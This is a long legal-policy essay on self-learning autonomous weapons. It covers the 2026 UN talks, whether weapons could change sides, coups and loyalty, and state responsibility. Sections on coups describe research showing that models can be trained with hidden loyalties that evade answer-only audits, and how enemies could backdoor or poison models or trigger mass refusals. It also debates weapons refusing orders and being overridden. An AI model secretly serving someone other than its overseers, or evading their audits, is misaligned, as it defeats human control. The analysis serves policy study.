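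This draft comes closer than the other proposals to a rule against weapons changing sides through learning, but nearly every part of it is open to dispute. It did not define mission parameters. They might be only the settings that a commander chooses before launch, such as the area, the duration and the type of target. If so, the drone that attacked its launch truck complied, because its mission was still to destroy enemy supply trucks and only the features by which it recognised them had changed. If mission parameters include those features, the rule would cover the change.

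The word "significantly" causes the same problem as "substantially" in the American directive, since small updates can add up. The phrase "without human intervention" is also unclear, because the drone's operators had marked the captured trucks as successful hits, and the army could argue that this was human intervention. The clause would not cover a case where an enemy loads a new key into a captured drone, because a human, not the drone, would be making the change.

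The draft listed this clause among the measures that states "should" take. Its actual prohibitions reflected both sides of the dispute over indiscriminate weapons. One banned using inherently indiscriminate weapons, and another banned using autonomous weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited "in the circumstances of their use". The second would let an army fly the self-learning drone over the ocean but not over the road.

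The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. 谭, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats made large cuts on the last day of talks, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras switched off. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, along with provisions on ethics and on human review of targets selected by AI. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen.

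The loss of the word "predictable" matters especially for self-learning weapons, because a state could have used an explicit predictability requirement to argue against learning in the field without proving that the weapon was indiscriminate by nature.

Some states also limited what they were agreeing to. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from the hours before adoption, Türkiye's representative said the paragraph on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". On this reading, the drone that gradually learned to fly through valleys where no orders could reach it might be acceptable, because only its navigation had changed. Türkiye added that the report creates no new legal obligations and that the talks should not lead to a binding agreement.

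The report also has a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", which may matter if the learning happens outside the weapon. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that this is looser than the earlier requirement that components be functionally integrated. He thinks it could cover a shared network in which one sensor finds a target, an analytical program processes the data and a weapon elsewhere attacks. An army could therefore lock the model in every drone and still have a self-learning weapon, if a program on a distant server kept learning and sent the drones their targets. Sari doubts that states have settled how far the definition extends.

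### The Review Conference of November 2026

When the parties met again in November to decide what to do with the report, many wanted to start negotiating a treaty. More than 70 states had accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations by early September, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and their supporters argued that states wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind.

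JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia disagreed, raising procedural objections and maintaining that existing law already governs these weapons. In an earlier paper, Russia had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. Neither position depends on a view about learning. A government can believe that existing law forbids the most unpredictable weapons and still oppose a new treaty, but that leaves each state to decide which weapons those are.

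*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by someone who wanted a treaty, describes in detail how much the majority had given up by the end of the last night's bargaining. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal status left open. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

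The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of talks. JURIST reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. A majority could do that without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might stay out.

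For self-learning weapons, the missing reference to prohibitions may matter more than the change of verb. The group can still propose a ban on unpredictable weapons or a limit on learning, but its mandate does not require it to, and any state can block either proposal.

### Whether any text forbids a change of sides

None of the texts discussed here forbids a weapon from changing sides as such. The table compares how each text would apply to two of the drones described earlier, one that learned to attack its owner's trucks and one that accepted a key an enemy had loaded.

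| Text | Drone that learned to attack its owner's trucks | Drone that accepted an enemy's key |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ban on indiscriminate weapons | Covered only if civilians are also at risk | Not covered |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Not covered | States should consider protection against hacking |
| China's criteria, 2022 | Covered only if it has all five characteristics | Not covered |
| American and allied draft articles, 2023 | Not covered | Not covered |
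| Political Declaration, 2023 | States should monitor critical safety features | States should be able to deactivate it |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Covered if mission parameters include how it recognises targets | States should be able to deactivate it or make it disarm itself |
| ICRC proposal | Covered if its effects are too unpredictable | States must be able to deactivate it |

The entries on deactivation offer less protection than they appear to, because a former owner's stop order will not work on a drone that accepts only the enemy's key. A time-limited permission to operate would help, but the December draft allowed states to use an ordinary off switch instead.

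The texts that come closest to the first proposed rule call for predictability and human control, but neither guarantees that a weapon will stay on its owner's side. If an enemy plants a backdoor that makes a drone attack its owner's trucks whenever it sees a certain marking, the attack is entirely predictable to that enemy. A captured drone may also be under close human control by its captors.

The gap may exist partly because governments have seen no need to fill it. Every state already wants its weapons not to turn against it, but it may need outside pressure to spare another country's civilians. However, a weapon that has changed sides can also endanger people outside the army that lost control of it, so a government in a hurry may accept that risk for its own soldiers and also impose it on its neighbours.

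## Whether a weapon should obey its state in everything

Locked models, signed orders and off switches keep a weapon under the command of its state, which in practice means whoever runs the state. If a president decides to stay in power by force, he can use a weapon that cannot change sides to do it. Human soldiers can refuse an order or join the other side, and this has sometimes stopped a massacre or a coup. A rule against weapons changing sides may therefore protect an army but leave the citizens it serves more exposed to their own government.

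### When soldiers refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin led the resistance from the Russian parliament building, and thousands of people gathered outside to protect it. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit, an elite commando force, to storm the building. The unit's officers expected a bloodbath and refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Some soldiers had gone further than refusing, including Major Sergei Evdokimov, who put his tanks at the parliament's disposal on the first day.

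In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where members were gathering to vote it down. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, which Yoon denied. The troops did not, and all 190 members present voted to lift martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which a drone cannot do.

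According to the ICRC's study of customary international law, soldiers have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that is obviously illegal. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, superior orders excuse a war crime only if the order was not manifestly unlawful and the subordinate was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that a soldier can always refuse and that others expect him to do so, whereas a machine's limits are part of how it works.

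This check often fails. American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and few of those present tried to stop them. *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare* (Al-Rodhan, 2020) describes compassion as an irreplaceable human element in war that can change the course of events, but also notes the claim that robots would not feel the stress that makes soldiers break the rules. A machine that feels nothing would not have taken revenge on a village, but it also would not have intervened as the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did, when he landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

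Autonomous weapons also reduce the number of people who can refuse an order. Suppose a president needs 20 officers to attack his opponents, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one officer can launch enough drones to do the same job, the chance of obedience is 90%, and the president can replace an officer who refuses.

### Four meanings of loyalty

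People who want a loyal weapon may mean one that obeys its operator, the chain of command, the constitution or the law of war. In ordinary combat these usually require the same thing, but they conflict if someone orders an attack on a parliament.

Suppose a president is about to lose a vote that would remove him from office. He tells a general to have armed drones fire on the parliament building, and the general passes the order to the captain who operates them. The captain refuses. If the drones obey only their operator, they stay on the ground. If they obey the chain of command, the general can overrule the captain with a higher-ranking key, and they attack. But if the captain is the one plotting the attack and the president is trying to stop her, drones that obey only their operator would carry it out, while drones that obey the chain of command would stay on the ground.

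| What the drone obeys | President orders the attack, captain refuses | Captain orders the attack, president forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Its operator | Holds fire | Attacks |
| The chain of command | Attacks | Holds fire |
| The constitution | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| The law of war | Depends on whether there is a war and who is in the building | The same |

Obeying the constitution is the best answer in both cases, but it is the hardest to build into a weapon. Engineers can use cryptographic keys to make a drone obey an operator or a chain of command. To obey a constitution, the drone would have to judge what an order means and whether the person giving it has the authority.

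Even experts can disagree about which side is defending the constitution. In September 1993 President Yeltsin of Russia dissolved the parliament. The constitutional court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and the parliament declared his vice-president acting president. After armed supporters of the parliament attacked the television centre, Yeltsin's tanks shelled the parliament building, which the Alpha unit had refused to storm two years earlier. Both sides said they were defending the legal order, so a weapon loyal to the constitution would have had to choose between them.

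The law of war gives parliament only limited protection against a president who attacks it. That law applies only in armed conflict, so a president who attacks in peacetime breaks domestic law and human rights law instead. In a civil war, it would protect the members of parliament as civilians, but not the soldiers defending them. A drone could therefore kill those soldiers and clear the way for the president's men to enter, while complying fully with the law of war.

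The rule against changing sides does not settle whom a weapon should obey when the president and the parliament disagree, because both are part of the state that deployed it. Governments have mostly answered by appealing to the chain of command. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the UN weapons convention have affirmed that such weapons must operate within a "responsible chain of human command and control". This principle works well against a rogue captain, but poorly against a rogue president who heads the chain of command.

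### AI-enabled coups and hidden loyalties

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI replaced the people whose cooperation a coup requires. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The paper argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle. They would not have to replace the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

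In one of the paper's scenarios, a democracy ends up with such weapons without quite deciding to. Tension with a rival power is rising, and the army wants robots quickly. The head of state argues that they should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but give them no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders.

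The paper also warns of hidden loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its owner but secretly works for someone else. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely culprit. He could order the AI systems that develop the company's next model to make it secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor. Years later, the army might buy robots that pass every security test and then take part in a coup.

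There is already some evidence that hidden loyalties are possible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can train such loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and that the loyalties evade audits that examine only a model's answers. It also mentions a publicly deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is very far from a coup, and the paper describes the problem as tractable. A hidden loyalty has to benefit someone in particular, which gives investigators something to look for.

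Read literally, a rule against changing sides would not cover a weapon that was secretly loyal to someone other than its owner from the start. The rule works better if it also requires the state to establish whom a weapon serves before deploying it. This takes test flights as well as access to the training data and the model's internals.

Forethought's argument, made in April 2025, is limited to AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, which no system did at the time. Two of the three dangers it describes also depend on governments and armies deploying AI widely. But a president does not need a weapon that capable to get around a reluctant army. A drone that can only recognise vehicles and check signatures will never object to an order. It could not arrest ministers or run a television station, though, so its owner would still need some human followers.

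### Weapons that refuse unlawful orders

One response is to give machines a version of the soldier's duty. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government entrusts its power to such agents, someone must verify that they will obey the law even when instructed to break it. Forethought would extend this to autonomous weapons, which would sometimes refuse an order even when a military leader insisted that it was legal.

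A commercial version already exists in the long "constitution" Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them, and that Claude should think of itself as one of those others. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. If Claude sees a reason to depart from its instructions, it should prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic action.

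This preference for declining partly answers the objection from human conscience. A weapon that holds fire has not joined the enemy, and if its owner approved the refusal in advance, its allegiance has not changed at all. A state can therefore follow the rule against changing sides and still buy weapons that refuse to attack a parliament. However, Evdokimov's tanks defended the building, which a drone that can only refuse would not have done.

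A wrong refusal can be deadly, especially in air defence, and wrong refusals would probably outnumber correct ones, because unlawful orders are rare in most armies. Suppose an army gives its weapons 100,000 orders to attack, ten of which are manifestly unlawful. A test that catches 90% of the unlawful orders and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones would stop nine unlawful attacks and about 1,000 lawful ones. Officers would soon get used to overriding the weapon's refusals, and a coup plotter could exploit that habit.

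Letting users override a weapon's refusal is itself a problem. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog that should refuse when its blind owner tells it to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red. The paper assumes that a machine able to refuse also needs a command structure that lets the user overrule its objection. That makes sense for a guide dog, whose owner wants to cross safely. But in a coup, the person who can overrule the weapon may be the one who gave the unlawful order.

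An enemy could exploit the test too. If he knows that drones refuse orders from an illegitimate government, he can broadcast forged reports that the government has fallen. Soldiers would disagree about whether to believe the reports, but 1,000 drones running the same model might all stop fighting at once. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in Claude, which often has little context, cannot always verify the information it receives and may face deception designed to trigger a harmful intervention. The Pentagon's Emil Michael feared that a rogue developer might "poison the model", according to Fortune (2026).

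The hardest question is who writes the test. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that a machine that disobeys its user may still be doing what its developers intended. In that case, a weapon that refuses its general is obeying someone else, perhaps an unelected programmer. Michael objected to this in a television interview quoted by Gizmodo, complaining of a company's "policy preference" that is "baked into the model".

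In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) admires the seriousness of Anthropic's constitution but argues that publishing it does not give the company democratic authority. He also notes that the company told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The comparison with a soldier's conscience may therefore not apply to the models that soldiers use. Abiri thinks legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI helps to choose bombing targets.

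Some evidence suggests that it matters who writes an AI model's principles. Abiri describes a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's by only about half. The company's list has also changed over time. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the new one never uses the term "human rights".

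A parliament could write the test instead, but someone would still have to interpret it in a crisis. Forethought sees a danger in each of three ways to do this. If the weapon follows the intentions of the people who drafted the rules, those people gain too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading, a clever lawyer might find a loophole nobody anticipated.

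Later critics have also asked whether machines can have legal duties at all. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have such duties without the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality, but also examines the technical constraints. For weapons, the technical constraints matter more, because a legal duty is useless unless training makes the machine follow it. The experiments on insecure code suggest that later training for an unrelated purpose could weaken its compliance.

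### Leaving the judgement to people

Others would give the machine no judgement at all. Bellaby argues that a machine with real moral autonomy would have to be free to question everything, including whether its own side's lives matter more than the enemy's, and might conclude that killing its owners would do less harm overall. He considers such a machine too unreliable to be useful as a weapon. This is a good argument against giving a weapon a conscience, but a weaker one against giving it a fixed legal test, which does not let it reconsider whose side it is on.

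The practical case for leaving judgement to people is stronger. A small drone that can barely tell two makes of truck apart cannot judge who lawfully governs a country. The proposals for law-following AI better suit systems that plan operations and draft orders, which can read a constitution. A planning system that wrongly refuses also does less damage, because an officer can write the plan himself.

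If people are to supply the judgement, there have to be enough of them. Forethought recommends that nobody should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Different officers could each command a small group of weapons, or orders to a large group could need approval from several people, with a court able to veto them. In the earlier example, if each officer could command at most 50 drones, a president who wanted to send 1,000 would again need 20 officers, and the chance that nobody would refuse would fall from 90% back to 12%.

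Requiring several approvals would be too slow against incoming missiles, but an army could require them only for attacks inside its own country. Forethought also suggests a stricter rule, under which autonomous weapons would never fire on the country's own citizens and only human troops could deal with an uprising. A drone cannot reliably distinguish a citizen from an invader, so a fixed boundary around the capital would be easier to enforce, though the state would need to be able to lift it during an invasion. If lifting it required one key from the government and another from the speaker of parliament, a president could not do it alone, but an invader who captured the speaker would gain an advantage.

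None of this fully replaces a soldier on the spot. The troops in Moscow could see the crowd and change their minds at the last moment. An officer who launches a drone decides earlier and from farther away, and may be unable to call it back.

Officers can still change sides, and whether their weapons go with them depends on who controls the keys. If each drone obeys its local officer, a future officer like Evdokimov could use his drones to defend a parliament, but a traitor could also take his to the enemy. An army will want headquarters to be able to cancel an officer's keys, which would also let a president disarm any officer who refused to fire. Requiring a second authority outside the president's control to approve each cancellation would make it harder for a president to do this, but would also slow the response to a real traitor.

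## Why the weapon's acts count as acts of the deploying state

Whoever controls a weapon, it will sometimes kill people it should have spared, and the victims' government will want to know which state is responsible. The second proposed rule holds the deploying state responsible. Existing law usually does too, but on the basis of what the people who approved and launched the weapon did, and that difference matters once someone else is using it.

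### What attribution requires

The standard statement of the law is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to write down and develop international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regularly apply them, and much of their content is customary law.

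Under Article 2, a state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. For example, when a soldier kills an enemy soldier in battle, the killing is attributable to his state but normally breaches none of its obligations. When a smuggler murders a customs officer across the border, he commits a crime, but the murder is not attributable to his state. Conduct includes omissions, so a state can be responsible for something its officials failed to do.

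An act of a state is always something that a person or group did or failed to do. Crawford, in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2002), stresses that the link between that person or group and the state is legal and does not follow from cause and effect alone. In practice, the law holds a state responsible only for the conduct of its organs of government and of others who act under their direction, instigation or control, though in theory it could hold the state responsible for everything its citizens do.

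Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs to the state, whatever their function and however junior they are. The International Court of Justice has confirmed that this rule is customary, and *Responsibility and Reparation (Rules 149–150)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) names the armed forces in its statement of the customary rule for war. The conduct of the captain who launches a self-learning weapon therefore counts as the state's. The testers who passed its software and the officials who decided to buy it usually work for the state too, so their conduct also counts.

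Article 7 deals with organs that disobey. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire. When this failed, they took him to the local barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible even if their superiors had forbidden it, because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and with the means it gave them. Spain had defended such a rule in 1898 on the practical ground that there would usually be no way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. The players in the US-Chinese role-play reached a similar conclusion about a government that blames a faulty algorithm.

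A state does not answer for what its officials do as private individuals, but the law of war may remove this limit for soldiers. Under Article 91 of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949*, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, concludes that soldiers are always on duty in wartime and that the state answers even for a serious sexual crime by a soldier on leave. The International Law Commission concludes only that Article 91 covers acts that soldiers commit against orders.

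Kalshoven (1991), in *State Responsibility for Warlike Acts of the Armed Forces*, traces the rule to Article 3 of the Hague Convention of 1907, which is older than the protocol and, unlike it, binds the United States. According to the ICRC, most writers and courts think the responsible state owes compensation to the injured state, and that individual victims have no right to it.

### Why the weapon is an instrument

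Article 91 refers to "persons", and the Commission looks for conduct by a human being or a group. A drone is neither, so the law treats it as something that people use. In the Caire case, Mexico was responsible for what its officers did, without any need to decide whether their guns were organs of the state.

It is less obvious that this works for a weapon that picks its own targets. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that attribution also needs a causal link between the breach and something a human being did or failed to do, and that an operator who cannot influence the outcome may not provide one. She notes that several other lawyers consider the question easy, because everything soldiers do on duty is attributable to the state whether or not they use AI, but she thinks they overlook the need for this link.

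She looks for the people who did influence it. If software only helps a soldier see a target he can also see for himself, his own conduct is enough. An air defence system in automatic mode may give its operator a few seconds to stop an attack and very little information to judge it by. The conduct that matters then is deciding to deploy and activate the system and setting the limits within which it may fire.

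Systems that recommend targets for a person to approve fall in between. The operator formally decides, but may be unable to check a recommendation that rests on more data than anyone could read. Boutin would attribute a wrongful strike to the state through the operator if he had real control, and otherwise through the commanders and officials who chose to use the system. She concludes that military AI leaves no gap in state responsibility.

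Her disagreement with the lawyers who find the question easy rarely changes the result, because the operator and the officials normally serve the same state. Even if the operator's part was too small to count, the minister's part still counts, so the same government is responsible. The disagreement could change the result if the operator and the officials served different states, as they might in an alliance.

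A weapon's acts also remain linked to the state after it learns in the field. The International Law Commission's test is whether an event is "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the state. Suppose a drone kills civilians after a month of learning in the field. Officials approved a weapon that would keep changing, operators supplied the feedback it learned from, and a commander launched it although nobody had tested the new version. These are all acts of the state, and the drone did what it did because of them. These people chose a weapon whose results they could not foresee, so their failure to foresee the deaths does not break the connection.

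Like a self-learning weapon, a police dog learns from experience, and it sometimes bites the wrong person. The police force still answers for the bite because an officer brought the dog and let it go, and nobody needs to ask whether the dog was following the law.

The link between the state and the weapon's acts is weakest when the weapon operates alone for a long time. If an armed underwater vehicle attacks a ferry in its tenth week at sea, the last order may be ten weeks old. But a state's omissions count as well as its actions, and a navy that leaves a self-learning weapon unchecked for ten weeks is failing to act on every one of those days. The guiding principle that humans must remain responsible for such weapons fits this approach, since it keeps attention on the people who could have acted.

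### Whether a learning weapon is more like a soldier

A weapon that rewrites its own rules resembles a soldier in some ways. The state trains it, gives it a mission and sends it out without knowing every choice it will make. When a private shoots a prisoner, the victim's government doesn't have to show that a general's decision caused the shot. If the law treated the weapon as an agent of the state, the victim's government wouldn't have to look for a human decision behind a drone strike either.

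Article 8 attributes to a state the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Boutin considers whether a future machine could count as such a person if it were so independent that its link to any human conduct was too weak for attribution. Its acts would then be directly attributable to the state, and Article 7 might apply when it exceeded its instructions. She resists the idea because it implies that machines can have moral agency or legal personality, and she would rather preserve the role of human beings.

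The wording of the articles supports her. Article 8 covers a "person or group of persons". Article 4 also mentions an "entity", but the Commission uses this word for a natural or legal person, such as an official or a government department. A drone would therefore need legal personality to count as an entity.

A practical objection to treating the weapon as an agent seems stronger. Soldiers can desert, and a soldier who has joined the enemy no longer acts for the state he left. If a drone were an agent, its government could argue that it had deserted too. Article 8 would make this argument easier, because it does not cover conduct that was only loosely connected with an operation and that "escaped from the State's direction or control". A government could describe almost any change of sides in those terms. The state might therefore avoid responsibility in the very case the second proposed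 rule is meant to cover.

An instrument cannot desert, so the weapon remains the instrument of the people who launched it until other people take it over. As long as somebody has to decide to switch the weapon on, treating it as an instrument gives its victims a stronger claim.

### One strike with six explanations

Suppose a state at war, here called the owner, flies a self-learning drone along a road near its border. The drone crosses into a neutral country and hits a market, killing 20 people. The neutral government finds the wreckage, which carries the owner's serial numbers, and wants to know which state is responsible. Assume that the strike violated international law, since whether a mistake can be a breach is a separate question. Which state is responsible then depends on who was using the drone.

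| What happened | Main article | State responsible for the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The drone learned wrongly | 4 | The owner |
| Its operator exceeded his orders | 4 and 7 | The owner |
| The enemy seized it in flight | 4 | The enemy |
| An armed group captured and reused it | 8 | None, unless a state controlled the group |
| The owner lent it to an ally | 4 or 6 | Usually the ally |
| The supplier's staff were running it | 5 or 8 | Usually the owner |

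In the first case, operators had spent a month marking strikes on rows of covered trucks as hits on supply depots. Traders at the market also park covered trucks in rows. The owner's soldiers launched the drone, so Article 4 applies even though they wanted to hit something else. The owner could argue that the drone had learned so much between the soldiers' decisions and the strike that the two were no longer sufficiently connected. No court has ruled on this argument, but it is weak if the soldiers relaunched the drone every morning.

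Suppose the software worked as intended, but the operator had orders to stay on his own side of the border and moved the drone's permitted area across it because he had heard of a depot there. Article 7 makes the owner responsible, since the operator was doing his job, although badly. Article 7 might not cover an operator who sent the drone to kill a personal enemy at the market. But his motive alone would not make the act private, and he used a weapon the army had given him, much as the officers who shot Caire did. If a tribunal nevertheless found that he had acted privately, the neutral country would have to rely on Diakonia's broad reading of Article 91.

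If the enemy had instead stolen the drone's key and steered it to the market, the enemy's soldiers would have been using it. The strike would then be attributable to the enemy under Article 4, no matter who built the drone or whose serial numbers it carries.

The result is less clear if the enemy only sent false position signals, so that the drone hit the market while its software placed it over the supply road. The owner's soldiers had still launched the drone, and it was carrying out their mission, but the enemy's soldiers had caused it to strike the wrong place. The International Law Commission accepts that the same conduct can be attributable to several states at once, so a tribunal might hold both states responsible. It might instead hold only the enemy responsible, if it decided that the enemy had turned the drone into its own weapon.

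A seizure is also hard to prove. Crawford quotes a tribunal that required identifying "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". Iran and the United States still disagree about whether anyone hijacked the American drone that Iran displayed in 2011. A neutral government whose only evidence was a crater and some wreckage would know much less than either.

### When an armed group uses the weapon

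Suppose an armed group overruns one of the owner's depots, loads its own keys into a drone and sends it to the market. The group is not an organ of any state, and private conduct is normally not attributable to a state. The owner may have taught the drone to attack covered trucks, but the group launched it and chose to use a weapon with that history. The neutral country may therefore have no state to hold responsible for the strike itself.

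There are exceptions. As the International Law Commission (2001) explains, a rebel movement may itself be responsible under international law for breaking the law of war. If it later becomes the government, Article 10 attributes its earlier conduct to the state. Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for a strike that it acknowledges and adopts as its own, though praise from a friendly president would probably not be enough.

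The most disputed exception concerns a group with a foreign sponsor. Under Article 8, the sponsor is responsible if the group acted on the sponsor's instructions or under its direction or control, and courts have disagreed about how much control is required.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The United States had financed them heavily and helped with planning. The court held it responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras did, since a group that depends on a sponsor can still commit crimes the sponsor did not order. To attribute the contras' violations to the United States, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

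The appeals chamber of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disagreed in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that "overall control" of an organised group was enough. A sponsor that financed and equipped the group also had to take part in planning and supervising its military operations, but did not have to direct each one. The Commission noted that the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide which rules of war applied, so it was not deciding state responsibility. In 2007, in a case about the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice kept its own test.

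The table shows how the two tests would apply to the strike on the market.

| What the sponsor did | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the group and gave it equipment | Not attributable | Not attributable |
| Also helped to plan and supervise its campaign | Not attributable | Attributable |
| Also directed the flight that hit the market | Attributable | Attributable |

Zigane argues in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026) that overall control suits AI weapons better. Humans have less control over how these weapons are used, and the weapons' algorithms are opaque, so it is extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. It is easier to show that the state helped to organise or plan the group's operations.

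This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but after the 2007 judgment a sponsor's lawyers would have the stronger case before the International Court of Justice. Article 8 concerns the relationship between the sponsor and the group. Messages or payments can reveal that relationship even if nobody can explain why the drone targeted the market, so the algorithm's opacity matters less than it first appears.

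Autonomy may make effective control easier to establish in some cases. Suppose the group launches a drone every morning, but the sponsor's engineers retrain its model every night and decide what kinds of vehicle it will attack. The engineers may have more influence over each strike than the fighter who launches the drone. The neutral country could argue that the sponsor controlled the operation, or that the engineers' own work was an act of the sponsor under Article 4. No court has considered either argument, and both would need evidence of who loaded which version of the software.

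### When an ally or a contractor uses the weapon

If the owner lends the drone to an ally whose own soldiers fly it, the ally becomes the deploying state and is responsible under Article 4, even if the owner expects to get the drone back.

The owner may also lend the crew. Article 6 attributes the conduct of borrowed organs to the state that borrowed them, but only if they act for its purposes and under its exclusive direction and control. In an old case, a British consul in Persia temporarily took charge of the French consulate and lost some papers. Britain was not responsible for his negligence because he had been acting for France. Allied troops rarely meet the condition in Article 6. If the crew still takes orders from home, the strike on the market remains the owner's act. If both governments give the orders together, the strike is attributable to both.

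It is harder to tell which state is directing a self-learning drone, because the ally's soldiers may launch it while the owner's engineers collect its recordings and send updates. On Boutin's reasoning, an ally's operator whose only role is to approve targets he cannot check may have contributed less to the strike than the people who chose the system. Those people may serve two governments, since the owner's engineers shaped the drone's behaviour and the ally's commanders decided to use it.

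An owner who is not responsible for the strike may still be responsible for helping. Article 16 covers a state that aids another in committing a wrongful act, and the International Law Commission attaches strict conditions:

- The helper must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful.
- It must give the help in order to facilitate that act, and the help must contribute significantly to it.
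- The act must also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it.

The owner would meet the first condition if its engineers had seen recordings of the drone attacking civilian trucks and knew that the ally would fly it over towns. It could still deny that it had lent the drone to help the ally kill civilians. The Commission adds that a state that gives aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it. Even a state that meets all the conditions for helping is responsible only for its own contribution. The article can also apply to a seller, which may have further duties under the law on arms transfers.

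Zigane believes American aid to Israel appears to meet these conditions. Washington had received official reports, including some from the UN, of violations in Gaza, some involving AI, and the aid was part of a policy of supporting Israel's operations. Israel denies that it attacks indiscriminately. Zigane's argument is weakest on intention, because the Commission requires an intention to facilitate the wrongful conduct itself, and a state can intend to help an ally fight without intending to help it break the law.

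Lastly, the supplier's employees may have been running the drone for the owner. If the owner has made them part of its armed forces, Articles 4 and 91 apply. The owner cannot avoid these articles by calling the employees contractors if they in fact act as an organ of the state.

If contractors remain outside the armed forces, Article 5 may apply. It covers companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison. Only the public part of their work counts as an act of the state. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts but whose ticket sales do not. By the same reasoning, launching an armed drone would count and replacing its battery would probably not. It is doubtful whether an ordinary maintenance contract confers governmental authority for either task, and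 the Commission calls the category covered by Article 5 narrow.

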